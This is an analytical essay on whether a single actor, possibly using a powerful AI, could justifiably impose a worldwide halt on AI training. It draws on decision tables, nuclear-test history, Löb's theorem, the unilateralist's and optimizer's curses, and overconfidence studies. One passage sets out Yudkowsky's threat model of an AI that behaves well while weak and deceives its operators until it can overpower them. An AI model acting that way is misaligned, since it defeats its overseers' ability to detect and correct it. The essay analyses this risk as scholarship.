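How bad each failure would be can matter even more than these probabilities. A failed halt might be worse than a failure by laboratories and governments acting separately, because some of them would notice their mistakes and could still correct them, whereas the actor might have the power to prevent any correction. Or it might be less bad, if the halt only wastes ten years and the alternative is extinction. The table keeps the probabilities of the first example and changes only how bad it is to fail by following the actor.

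| How bad it is to fail by following, compared with failing unaided | Following is better if the assessment is sound with probability |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | Above 0 |
| Equally bad | Above 0.53 |
| Twice as bad | Above 0.80 |
| Five times as bad | Above 0.96 |
| Eight times as bad or more | Never |

Raz's phrase "likely better to comply" could mean that the subject will more probably than not do better, or that she will do better on average, with her reasons properly weighted. An order with a 90 percent chance of a slight improvement and a 10 percent chance of ruin meets the first standard but not the second. The second reading seems closer to the spirit of the theory, since an authority that usually helps its subjects a little but sometimes destroys them is not doing them a service. On that reading, nobody can apply the thesis to the halt without knowing which row of the table describes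 our situation.

### Two first attempts with nuclear bombs

Before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether a bomb could start a chain reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Edward Teller had Emil Konopinski work on the problem. Hans Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, that Konopinski showed it to be "incredibly impossible". Further calculations by Bethe and Teller agreed, and the test went ahead. When James Conant, one of the leaders of the wartime research, saw the flash, he still thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire.

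Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin didn't write up the argument until 1946, so nobody could have relied on their report at Trinity. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces its main finding, that the air would always radiate away more energy than the reactions supplied. Wherever they were uncertain, they chose the most dangerous assumption, and they still found that the reaction would die out. Even so, they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

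The Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954 yielded 15 megatons, far more than forecast. Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference, gives a forecast of 6 megatons with a range of 4 to 8, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives 6 to 7. The bomb was the first American hydrogen bomb to use a solid fuel, lithium deuteride. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, 40 percent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6, and the designers didn't realize how much the fuel would add to the explosion. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the underlying theory, but their model left out a reaction of the other isotope, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout covered 7,000 square miles and irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

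Able physicists made both forecasts, and they knew how much depended on them. One difference is that the ignition problem needed only an inequality, which would still hold if any errors were on the safe side, while the Bravo designers had to predict a number. But pessimistic inputs protect a calculation only against mistakes in those inputs. If the ignition model had left out something like lithium-7, pessimistic inputs might not have been enough. Ord and colleagues make this point about risk estimates in general.

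The good result at Trinity is also weak evidence of how reliable such arguments are, because if this one had been wrong, nobody would be alive to record the error. Ord and colleagues describe a related oversight in the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator. The case relied on the fact that natural collisions in space hadn't destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see, but observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed and fixed the gap.

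The argument for a halt is more like the Bravo forecast, because it depends on a best guess about how rivals, governments and an unfamiliar AI will behave. It would hardly hold up under the most dangerous assumption on every uncertain point. An actor that could show that its subjects do better by following it even under those assumptions would have a much stronger case than any amount of confidence in its best guess could provide.

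### The subjects have no record either

A defender of the actor could object that this is unfair, because the subjects have never managed a transition to superhuman AI either, and their own judgment about the danger also rests on an argument that may be flawed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) supports this reply by comparing AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on, and rough, contested expert estimates are often all anyone has. When doing nothing is also an option to be weighed, people have to work with such estimates.

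This does show that the demand for 299 trials is unreasonable, since nobody should require of the actor what its alternatives can't provide. But the subjects do have some track record. Governments have kept some arms treaties and broken others, and companies have joined and left industry agreements. These cases resemble the AI problem only loosely, and they include many failures, but they are evidence about cooperation among the same parties that would have to cooperate on AI.

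A missing record on both sides favors neither, and the laboratory may be unable to settle on a single number. Suppose its evidence is compatible with any q from 0.3 to 0.8. It should ignore the order at one end of that range and obey it at the other, and it has no basis for choosing a value within the range. It still has to act on the day, and it might reasonably stop training, but like the one-day pause, that wouldn't amount to recognizing the actor's authority.

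The concern about large disasters also applies to the actor's own plan. *Big Bang, Low Bar* sets aside the worry about being swayed by tiny probabilities because the claimed chances of an AI disaster are far from tiny. The chance of disaster from an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else's AI is also far from tiny.

### A record made of small steps

The actor could instead try to build a track record. It might ask willing laboratories to stop for a week, publish its predictions of what will happen, and give up control on schedule. If that goes well, it could try a month, then a year. Littlewood and Strigini describe engineers outside software gaining confidence in much this way. For each new design, they change as little as possible in one that people already trust, and they focus the changes on the parts that proved weakest.

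They think the method works less well for software. A bridge that holds ten tons easily will probably hold eleven, but a program can work on a million inputs and fail on the next for reasons unrelated to load. A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the one it fixed. An actor that improves its AI after every step therefore can't treat its whole record as evidence about the improved system.

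Yudkowsky's argument about the "first critical try" is a more radical version of this worry. In the edition of *AGI Ruin* on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he says that people can learn a great deal from weak systems whose mistakes they survive. But at some point somebody runs an AI that would kill everyone if it were misaligned, and nobody would survive that mistake to learn from it. Safe conditions also differ from dangerous ones in ways that matter. An AI that can't yet overpower its operators never faces the choice of whether to do so, and one that benefits from being trusted has a reason to behave well until it can. Knowing nothing else, he says, one might guess that about half of superintelligence's alignment problems appear only after this kind of deception does. Test results for AI systems are evidence about how real the danger is, but the argument's logic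 doesn't depend on them.

In an invented example, a laboratory initially gives the actor a 50 percent chance of being sound, and a sound actor never fails at a small step. Half of all unsound actors have flaws that spoil one small step in five. The other half have flaws that appear only in the decisive act. After ten small steps without a failure, the laboratory should raise its estimate to about 64 percent. Further successes raise it by less and less, and it can never pass two thirds, because success at small steps is no evidence against flaws that appear only in the decisive act. Two thirds is above the threshold of 0.53 that applies when the two kinds of failure are equally bad, but below the threshold of 0.80 that applies when failing under the actor is twice as bad. Even an endless series of successes would raise the estimate to 0.80 only if no more than a quarter of unsound actors had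 hidden flaws.

The disagreement is about how much of what could go wrong stays hidden until the end. Yudkowsky thinks a great deal does. He allows that researchers might foresee the later problems, produce them early in the laboratory and find solutions that carry over, but he doubts they would catch all the dangerous ones. If AI systems change gradually as they become more capable, the last small step may resemble the decisive one closely enough to be good evidence. Yudkowsky's argument for a sharp break may be flawed, and the laboratory should give it a probability like any other argument. Castle Bravo is a reason for some caution about gradualism, though. The United States had already exploded a hydrogen bomb with liquid fuel, and the change to solid fuel was enough to make the forecast wrong by a factor of 2.5.

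Small steps would show some things about the people in charge more directly, such as whether they admit failures and whether governments cooperate with them. It is harder to learn this way whether they would hand back power after the full halt, because even people who meant to keep it would have good reason to return it after a week.

Taking small steps would also make the actor more like an ordinary authority with a history. If a ten-year halt consists of 120 monthly halts, each of which subjects can examine and refuse to renew, there may never be a single decisive act. Small steps also give rivals plenty of warning, which is dangerous according to Critch's argument about racing. An actor that wants to surprise everyone can't take small steps in public, and its subjects can't judge it by steps it takes in secret.

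Littlewood and Strigini (2011) mention another option for systems whose safety nobody can demonstrate in advance. Society can accept a less strict requirement at first and openly treat this as a political decision about how much risk is acceptable. An actor that imposes the halt without anyone's agreement makes that decision for everybody.

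## Formal limits on an actor's judgment of itself

The actor that orders the halt has to interpret its plans and test results with the same judgment it is trying to assess. If its AI drew up the plan, its leaders may even ask that AI whether the plan is sound.

William Alston (1986) called an argument epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes an example by Jonathan Vogel (2000). Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. She does the same with other readings, never checking the tank. After many readings, she infers from this record that the gauge is reliable.

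The gauge was certain to get a perfect score whether or not it worked, so the score should not change Roxanne's confidence in it. If she started out 50 percent sure that the gauge worked, she should still be 50 percent sure after ten thousand readings.

The actor would be making Roxanne's mistake if its AI predicted that a small intervention would avert a disaster, judged afterwards that it had, and counted this as a success. If the AI instead predicted that the intervention would cut a data center's power use, anyone could check the electricity meter. But the actor's claim to authority depends mostly on predictions of the first kind.

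Alston didn't think that circularity always ruins an argument. Nobody can show that perception is reliable without relying on perception somewhere. Alston held a form of reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a sufficiently reliable source. On this theory, people whose eyesight is in fact good can come to know this from its track record, and an actor with good judgment could come to know that its judgment is good. But Alston admitted that crystal-ball gazing, *if* it is reliable, can also be shown to be reliable by its own record, so the argument doesn't help anyone tell good sources from bad ones.

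Vogel concluded that reliabilism must be false. Stewart Cohen (2002) argued that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that it is reliable. Requiring them to know this first would avoid the problem, but they would then need a second source to check the first and a third to check the second, which makes it hard to see how anybody knows anything.

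We can leave this dispute open, because the actor is in a worse position than someone who trusts her eyes, for two reasons. First, it has specific reasons to doubt itself, including the record of human overconfidence and the fact that informed people disagree with it. Once people have a reason to doubt a source, they can't remove the doubt by consulting the same source. The philosopher David James Barnett goes further and argues that it is illegitimate to rely on a questionable source about *any* matter, not just its own reliability. If he is right, an actor whose judgment is in question can't use that judgment to establish how dangerous AI is, either. Second, nobody has an alternative to perception, but a rival laboratory can rely on its own judgment instead of the actor's.

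Self-examination can still catch some errors. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman pointed out that if vision were randomly unreliable, it would produce masses of inconsistent beliefs, and people would notice. An actor can likewise ask its AI the same question in twenty different ways and see whether the answers agree. This would expose random errors but do little to expose a systematic one, such as a mistaken theory of AI risk that affects all twenty answers.

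### Löb's theorem

An AI might try to avoid the need for a track record by proving mathematically that its own reasoning is sound. Results in logic from the mid-twentieth century limit how far it can do this.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a system for reasoning about the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel found a way to code statements as numbers, so that PA can express claims about what is provable in PA. Write □B for "there is a proof of B in PA". The claim that PA is sound about B, meaning that if B is provable then it is true, is then

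□B → B

Since everything provable in PA is true, one might expect to be able to prove this in PA for every B. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that one can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that PA proves □B → B only in the trivial case where it already proves B itself. In symbols, with ⊢ for "proves":

If PA ⊢ □B → B, then PA ⊢ B.

The proof uses a self-referential statement L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then B", and it runs roughly as follows:

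1. Assume that PA proves □B → B.
2. If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then B", because the two are equivalent. It is also provable that L is provable. Together these give a proof of B, so □L → □B.
3. From steps 1 and 2, □L → B.
4. But □L → B is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L.
5. Since PA proves L, it also proves □L, and by step 3 it proves B.

Now let B be the false statement 0 = 1. The claim □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 means that PA never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that PA is consistent. If PA proved this claim, by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove that it is. It can't prove its general soundness either, since that would include this case. The same holds for any consistent system that is at least as strong as PA and whose axioms a computer could list.

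Mathematicians can prove that PA is consistent in a stronger system, such as standard set theory, but the stronger system can't prove its own consistency. Even if a system could, the proof wouldn't be reassuring, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. Roxanne's test of her gauge has the same problem, since a faulty gauge would also pass.

### Trusting a smarter successor

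Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying AI in a 2013 draft. They considered an AI that builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. If the successor is more intelligent, the AI can't check each of the successor's future actions, because predicting them all would require being as intelligent as the successor. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* compares the AI's position to that of the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue. They couldn't predict its moves, but they understood how it searched, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and doing so effectively.

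The AI therefore needs a general argument about its successor, such as that the successor will act only when it has proved that the action is safe, and whatever it proves is true, so its actions will be safe. If both use the same formal system, the second premise requires the AI to prove that its own system is sound, which Löb's theorem rules out. The AI could prove that a weaker system is sound and build a successor that uses it. But that successor would face the same limit, so each generation would have to use a weaker system than the last.

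*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) examines how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. The actor's leaders face a similar problem. They have to decide whether to rely on an AI whose plan they may not be able to follow, and they can do so only by reasoning about what kind of system it is.

Löb's theorem is about proof, and agents that reason with probabilities can avoid part of the difficulty. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves these probabilities as it computes for longer. They showed that such a "logical inductor" trusts its later beliefs. For most statements φ,

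P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > 0.95) ≥ 0.95, approximately.

So if the algorithm currently gives φ a low probability, its probability for φ conditional on that number rising above 95 percent after more computation is still at least about 95 percent. People reason the same way when they assume they will understand a problem better tomorrow.

The exception is a statement such as "my later self will give this statement a probability below 0.5". If the present self supposes that the later probability is exactly 0.5, it should give the statement a probability near zero, because the statement would then be false. If it supposes only that the later probability is extremely close to 0.5, it should give the statement a probability of roughly 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the self-trust result therefore gives the present self only limited-precision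 access to its later beliefs. This limit seems minor, since the halt does not depend on such paradoxes.

But the trust that logical induction restores is of little use to the actor. The result concerns the long run, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything". The result also concerns logical facts, which a reasoner can work out by thinking for longer, but the actor can't work out how governments will use a ten-year halt just by thinking.

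Demski and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, agents that choose whatever they expect to be best will trust themselves. By their definition, an agent trusts its later self if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to change it. In one version, the agent trusts itself only because of what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". A better version requires the agent to know, or overestimate, how good its future choice will be before knowing what it will choose, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. An agent that trusts itself in this sense may still be badly wrong, so learning that the actor's AI does so would not help a laboratory decide whether to obey the actor.

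Real AI systems may still be reliable, and people may still have good evidence about them. Today's systems don't act by proving theorems in a fixed formal system, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Human beings can't prove their own soundness either, yet patients have good reason to trust some surgeons. Engineers can prove useful things about particular programs, usually by reasoning about the program from outside. The theorem rules out one way for an actor to certify itself, but it doesn't change the strength of the actor's other evidence. Demski and colleagues say that results like theirs are still far from offering significant practical advice.

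### The unilateralist's curse

In the discussion so far, the actor might be the only one in the world able to impose a halt. But if Yudkowsky is right that rivals would soon catch up with the leading developer, several developers could impose a halt, and the developer that does so is unlikely to be typical of them.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013; later version 2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider agents who care only about the common good and can each undertake an initiative that affects all the others. They show that if each agent acts on her own judgment, the initiative goes ahead more often than it should.

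Suppose five developers could each impose the halt, and the halt would do harm, with a value of −1 on a scale where doing nothing is 0. Each developer estimates this value independently, with normally distributed errors that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. A developer imposes the halt if its estimate is above 0.

For this to happen, a developer's estimate has to be more than one standard deviation too high, which has a probability of about 16 percent. The probability that at least one of the five goes ahead is

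1 − 0.841⁵ ≈ 0.58

So a harmful halt happens 58 percent of the time, even though every developer is altruistic and unbiased. The developers who act have an average estimate of about +0.5, which is 1.5 too high. A developer with an estimate of +0.5 cannot tell from the estimate alone that it is too high, because the developer would often see the same figure if the halt were a good idea.

The curse also affects what a subject can learn from the order. Suppose a laboratory thinks it equally likely that the halt is worth +1 or −1. If only one developer could have given the order, and that developer would give it 84 percent of the time if the halt were good and 16 percent if it were bad, then receiving it should make the laboratory 84 percent confident that the halt is good. If any of five such developers could have given it, the laboratory should be only 63 percent confident. If very many could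 have, somebody would almost certainly have given the order in either case, so receiving it is almost no evidence that the halt is good.

The case for a halt weakens further if the laboratory learns that the other four developers considered imposing one and decided against it. One estimate above zero and four below are about 150 times as likely if the halt is bad as if it is good, so the laboratory should put the chance that it is good below 1 percent. The same reasoning applies to the AI actor. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less. An actor that learns of four refusals should ask what the others saw. If it acts before the others have considered the matter, their inaction is not evidence about whether the halt is good.

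### The optimizer's curse

A developer with no rivals can still make a similar mistake when it chooses among several plans. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than they estimated, even if none of their estimates is biased. This is because the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one they overestimated.

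Suppose the actor compares three plans that are each worth zero, again with independent errors of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will on average be 0.85. With ten plans it will be about 1.5, and with a thousand about 3.2. An actor whose AI can search through thousands of plans will therefore find one that looks excellent even if all of them are worthless. A better AI may also make smaller errors, which would reduce the problem, but searching more widely without judging more accurately makes it worse.

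The problem is smaller when one option really is much better than the rest. Smith and Winkler found that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. This still held after they revised some of their numbers in a 2007 *Correction* to fix an error in their simulation model. An actor relying on simulations would also have to allow for such errors.

The two curses add up. If five developers each evaluate three different plans whose true value is −1, any of fifteen estimates could come out above zero, and the probability that somebody carries out a harmful plan rises from 58 to about 93 percent.

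### The Bayesian correction and what it needs

There is a standard correction for both curses. Before looking at its own estimate, a developer should have a view of how good such acts tend to be, which statisticians call a prior. It should then combine the two. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate x has errors of standard deviation σ, the corrected value is

(σ²m + τ²x) / (σ² + τ²)

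Suppose the prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The formula then gives the halfway point between the prior mean and the estimate x, which is (x − 1)/2. A developer whose estimate is +0.5 should correct it to −0.25 and do nothing. It should act only if its estimate is above 1. When the halt is really worth −1, an estimate that high requires an error of more than two standard deviations, which has a probability of about 2.3 percent. The chance that at least one of five developers acts falls from 58 percent to about 11 percent.

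The result depends heavily on the prior. If its mean is 0 and nothing else changes, the correction never turns a positive estimate negative, so the chance is 58 percent again. A mean of −2 lowers the chance to under 1 percent, and a mean of +1 raises it to 97 percent. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will kill everyone by default might well start from a positive mean. Someone who thinks mainly of past seizures of power might start from −2. This is the reference class problem again, since each prior comes from a different choice of similar cases.

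The developers also have to know how large their errors are. If they believe that σ is 1 when it is really 2, they will still act on any estimate above 1. An error of only one standard deviation is then enough to make them act on a halt worth −1, so the harmful halt again happens 58 percent of the time, and the correction doesn't help them even though they applied it perfectly.

In many fields people can estimate m, τ and σ from past cases. A blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from a group of comparable options. An oil company that has drilled two hundred wells can compare its forecasts with the results to learn how good wells usually are and how far off its geologists tend to be. There is no such record for global halts, so the actor has to supply all three numbers from its own judgment, and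 σ measures how good that judgment is. If the actor uses the correction to decide whether it can trust itself, its reasoning is partly circular. It could compute the result for a wide range of priors and error sizes and act only if the halt looks good on all of them, but an act as disputed as this one probably wouldn't pass.

### Deliberation and deferral

The developers could also talk to each other. The entry on the unilateralist's curse at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists three remedies: a group decision procedure, deliberation before acting, and a norm of deferring to the other members. The table shows how often five developers would impose a halt worth −1 or one worth +1 under different rules. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 in every row and are independent in all but the fifth.

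| Rule | A harmful halt goes ahead | A good halt goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer may act on its own estimate | 58% | Over 99% |
| Any developer may act after the Bayesian correction (prior mean −1) | 11% | 97% |
| At least three of the five must favor it | 3% | 97% |
| The average of the five estimates must be above zero | 1% | 99% |
| The same, if half the variance of the errors is common to all five | 10% | 90% |
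| All five must favor it | 0.01% | 42% |

Here, majority voting and averaging prevent more harmful halts than the Bayesian correction does, block few good ones, and need no prior. An actor that could consult four independent and equally well-informed peers would have little reason not to.

The difficulty is that developers who read the same research and take advice from similar AI systems will share many of their errors, as the separate teams of programmers did. If half the variance is shared, averaging lets through a harmful halt 10 percent of the time, and adding more developers cannot bring this below about 8 percent.

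Strict deferral has a different drawback. If all five must agree, they will impose a good halt less than half the time, and if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, failing to act could be the worst possible mistake. Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity" that would discourage unilateral action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't support this principle, and quotes a passage in which Bostrom and colleagues concede the point. However, the objection is weaker for the halt than for most unilateral acts. When a lone dissenter publishes a mistaken theory, others can correct it, but a decisive actor might have the power to stop others from correcting its mistakes.

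The actor might also claim to be an exception. Suppose its AI really is much better than the other four actors' AIs, so its errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 and theirs have a standard deviation of 1. On its own, it would order a harmful halt about 4 times in 10,000. If it averaged its estimate with the other four, the group would do so about 67 times in 10,000. This actor does better by ignoring its peers or giving them very little weight. But an actor whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, and who believes it is 0.3, would reason the same way and order a harmful halt 16 percent of the time. If the rule is to defer to others unless one is much more reliable than they are, each actor still has to judge its own reliability.

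Deliberation would also reveal the plan to the other developers, who might then race to finish first, as Critch warned. The actor could avoid this by consulting only its own staff or several copies of its AI, but their errors would be far from independent. If it instead consulted its rivals and agreed to be bound by their vote, the halt would go ahead only if most of them wanted it, which is closer to Critch's pivotal process than to a unilateral act. If it consulted them but kept the power to overrule them, it would be better informed, but it would still have to decide by itself whether its judgment was good enough to override theirs.

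## Experiments and forecasting records on human self-assessment

An actor deciding whether to override its rivals has to estimate its chance of success, how its judgment compares with theirs, and how large its errors might be. Psychologists have tested how well people make such estimates, mostly with quizzes and questionnaires. People make systematic mistakes, but they do not always overestimate themselves.

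### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, point out that researchers had used "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate, as when people give ranges they are 90 percent sure contain the right answer, for quantities such as the length of the Nile, but half of the ranges are wrong.

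Eighty-two people recruited at Carnegie Mellon University each took eighteen ten-question trivia quizzes. Before and after each quiz, they gave a probability for every possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more money for more accurate probabilities. The table shows the average results just after each quiz, before the participants saw the answers.

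| Difficulty | Actual score | Estimate of own score | Error in comparing oneself with the other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | 0.48 points too favorable |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.04 points too favorable |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 1.36 points too unfavorable |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores but underrated themselves relative to others. Moore and Healy explain both errors by what people expect beforehand. Suppose a student expects to get 5 questions right, but after a hard quiz she feels that she got 1. Her impression may be wrong, so she settles on a figure between the two, say 2. She knows even less about how another student did, so her guess for him stays closer to 5, say 3. If both actually got 1, she has overestimated her own score and wrongly thinks she did worse than he did. Her estimates are pulled toward a prior, as in the Bayesian correction,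 so a rational student could make both errors.

Halting AI training worldwide is an extremely hard task. These results suggest that an actor would overestimate its chance of success but not overrate itself compared with its rivals. This distinction matters because Raz's test is comparative. The danger of overplacement is greater if the actor has come to find this kind of work easy. Moore and Healy cite evidence that new drivers think they are worse than average and experienced drivers think they are better. A laboratory that has led its field for years may feel similarly experienced, even though no one has ever halted AI training worldwide.

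Overprecision was more consistent. Participants were about 90 percent confident in ranges that contained the true score only 73 percent of the time. Before they had seen any of the quiz questions, the figure was 55 percent. Earlier experiments by other researchers mostly found figures between 30 and 50 percent. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that overprecision increases with age, with little sign that the other two errors do. The heads of companies and governments may therefore be more prone to overprecision than students are.

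Overprecision undermines the Bayesian correction, which requires developers to know how large their errors are. If errors are normally distributed, a hit rate of 73 percent means that they are about 1.5 times as large as people believe, and 55 percent means about 2.2 times. In the earlier example, five developers applied the correction to a harmful halt, and at least one of them went ahead 11 percent of the time. This rises to 38 percent if their errors are 1.5 times as large as they believe, and to 63 percent if they are 2.2 times as large. Quiz scores are only a crude guide to how well developers would judge geopolitical questions, but even moderate overprecision removes much of the protection the correction provides.

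### The Dunning-Kruger effect

People often say that incompetent people lack the skill to recognize their own incompetence. The idea comes from *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), which reported that the lowest-scoring quarter of participants scored, on average, at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd.

Much of this pattern would appear even if poor performers had no special lack of insight. Suppose that everyone guesses they are at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, who are really at about 12.5 on average, will overestimate themselves by 52.5 points, and the top quarter, at 87.5, will underestimate themselves by 22.5. The best performers are closer to the number everyone guesses, but they know no more about their own ability than the worst do. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, gave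 929 people an intelligence test and analyzed the results with methods that avoid this problem. They found no clear sign that less able people judged themselves less accurately.

So a rival laboratory can't conclude that an actor is incompetent just because it is very confident. An actor with excellent engineers also shouldn't assume that their skill protects it from misjudging itself.

### Seeing bias in other people

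In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked people how prone they were to eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, 24 Stanford students rated themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. This difference might only reflect the students' high opinion of Stanford students in general, so the next survey asked 30 others to compare themselves with their classmates. They rated themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, a smaller gap that was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. A third survey, of 76 travelers at San Francisco's airport, again found that people considered themselves less biased than those around them.

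These samples are small, but the main result has held up. Researchers who repeated Pronin and colleagues' work with 45 students in Hong Kong and two groups of 303 and 621 Americans found an average gap of about one standard deviation between how biased people rated themselves and how biased they rated the average person. If the answers were normally distributed, about 84 percent of people rated themselves as less biased than average. The original surveys found no such gap for failings that people can easily notice in themselves, such as procrastination, but the larger samples showed a small one.

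When 84 percent of people claim to be less biased than average, the claim is weak evidence that any one of them is. If half of all people really are less biased than average, then at most 50 of the 84 in every hundred who make the claim are right, or about 60 percent. A rival laboratory should therefore give almost no weight to an actor's sincere statement that it has examined itself for bias and found little.

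Telling people about the problem doesn't seem to help much. The 621 Americans also rated their own personalities, generally as better than average, and then read an explanation of why people rate themselves this way. Only 18 percent conceded that their ratings might have been too favorable. People who think they are less biased than their peers are also less receptive to useful advice. The cause of the blind spot is still unclear, according to *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people look inward for signs of bias, find none because biases mostly work unnoticed, and conclude that they see things as they are. When somebody disagrees with them, they usually decide that the other person is biased.

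This could seriously damage the actor's reasoning. Because of the unilateralist's curse, it ought to become less confident if it learns that other developers have decided against a halt. But it could easily tell itself that they were protecting their revenue, which may be true. The actor would also gain a lot from being the one that stops everybody else, and it would have more trouble seeing how that affected its own judgment than seeing how revenue affected theirs.

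People seem to think especially well of their own morals. Tappin and McKay (2017), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, had 270 people rate themselves and the average person on traits related to morality, competence and sociability. Some difference between the two ratings can be reasonable, since people know much more about themselves than about strangers. Even after the analysis allowed for this, virtually everyone inflated their moral qualities, and by more than they inflated the others. The study used a single sample and measured how consistent people's ratings were, not how well anyone behaved. Still, self-assessment is apparently worst for moral character, and an actor's promise to give up control after ten years rests largely on its leaders' opinion of their own character.

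### Power and the desire for it

*Power and overconfident decision-making* (Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports five experiments on whether power makes people overconfident. In some, participants recalled a time when they had power over somebody. In another, the researchers assigned them to high-power or low-power roles. People who felt powerful made overconfident decisions that lost them money. The effect disappeared when their power wasn't on their minds, and when the researchers made them feel incompetent in the area where they had power.

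Later evidence is weaker. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) asked participants to imagine either having power, by choosing a new flatmate, or lacking it, by badly needing a room. About 80 participants then rated how well they understood everyday procedures such as tying a tie, and explained some of them. On a seven-point scale, those who had imagined choosing a flatmate rated their knowledge at 4.43, and trained judges rated their explanations at 3.88. For those who had imagined needing a room, the figures were 4.24 and 4.20. The difference was statistically significant, but power accounted for only about 6 percent of the variance left after other factors, and Körner and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance. In their second experiment, with 202 people, power had no detectable effect on how far participants overrated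 their understanding of zippers and toilets, although those who imagined having power felt much more powerful.

Other results are also mixed. People with more power take less advice, and in one experiment their final judgments were less accurate. But a student replication project failed to reproduce the main result of a related study, *From Power to Inaction*. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review, reports that power produces marked overconfidence, particularly in narcissistic people.

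It is hard to say how any of this carries over to an actor that could shut down every data center on Earth. Researchers can't randomly assign people that much power, and ten minutes of imagining being in charge of a flat may be a poor substitute. The kind of people who end up with power may also matter more than power's effect on them. *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (Mayiwar, Løhre and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier experiment and found the association stated in its title. If people who want to lead already tend to be overconfident, those in a position to order a halt may be more overconfident than the average participant in these experiments, even if power has no further effect on them.

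### Forecasts that somebody checked

The actor's case depends on predictions, and researchers have kept good records of how accurately informed people predict. The best known is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people whose work involved commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Typical questions offered three possibilities, such as a quantity rising, falling or staying about the same. On average, the experts did little better than they would have by giving each possibility the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolated from the past.

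Experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily were more accurate than those who explained most things by one big theory. The second group did especially badly when making long-range forecasts in their own field. An actor that specializes in AI, relies on one account of how AI goes wrong, and has to predict what will happen over ten years is in an uncomfortably similar position. These findings are averages, however, and a person with one big theory will sometimes have the right theory when nobody else does.

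Tetlock's experts mostly predicted events they couldn't influence, whereas the actor has to predict what its own intervention would do. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard people would work at a dull typing task under fifteen incentives. The experts' average forecast was close to the real results and was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual forecasts. Academic rank, number of citations and field made no difference to accuracy. As a group, the experts were better than nonexperts at predicting how much effort each incentive would produce, but not at ranking the incentives from best to worst.

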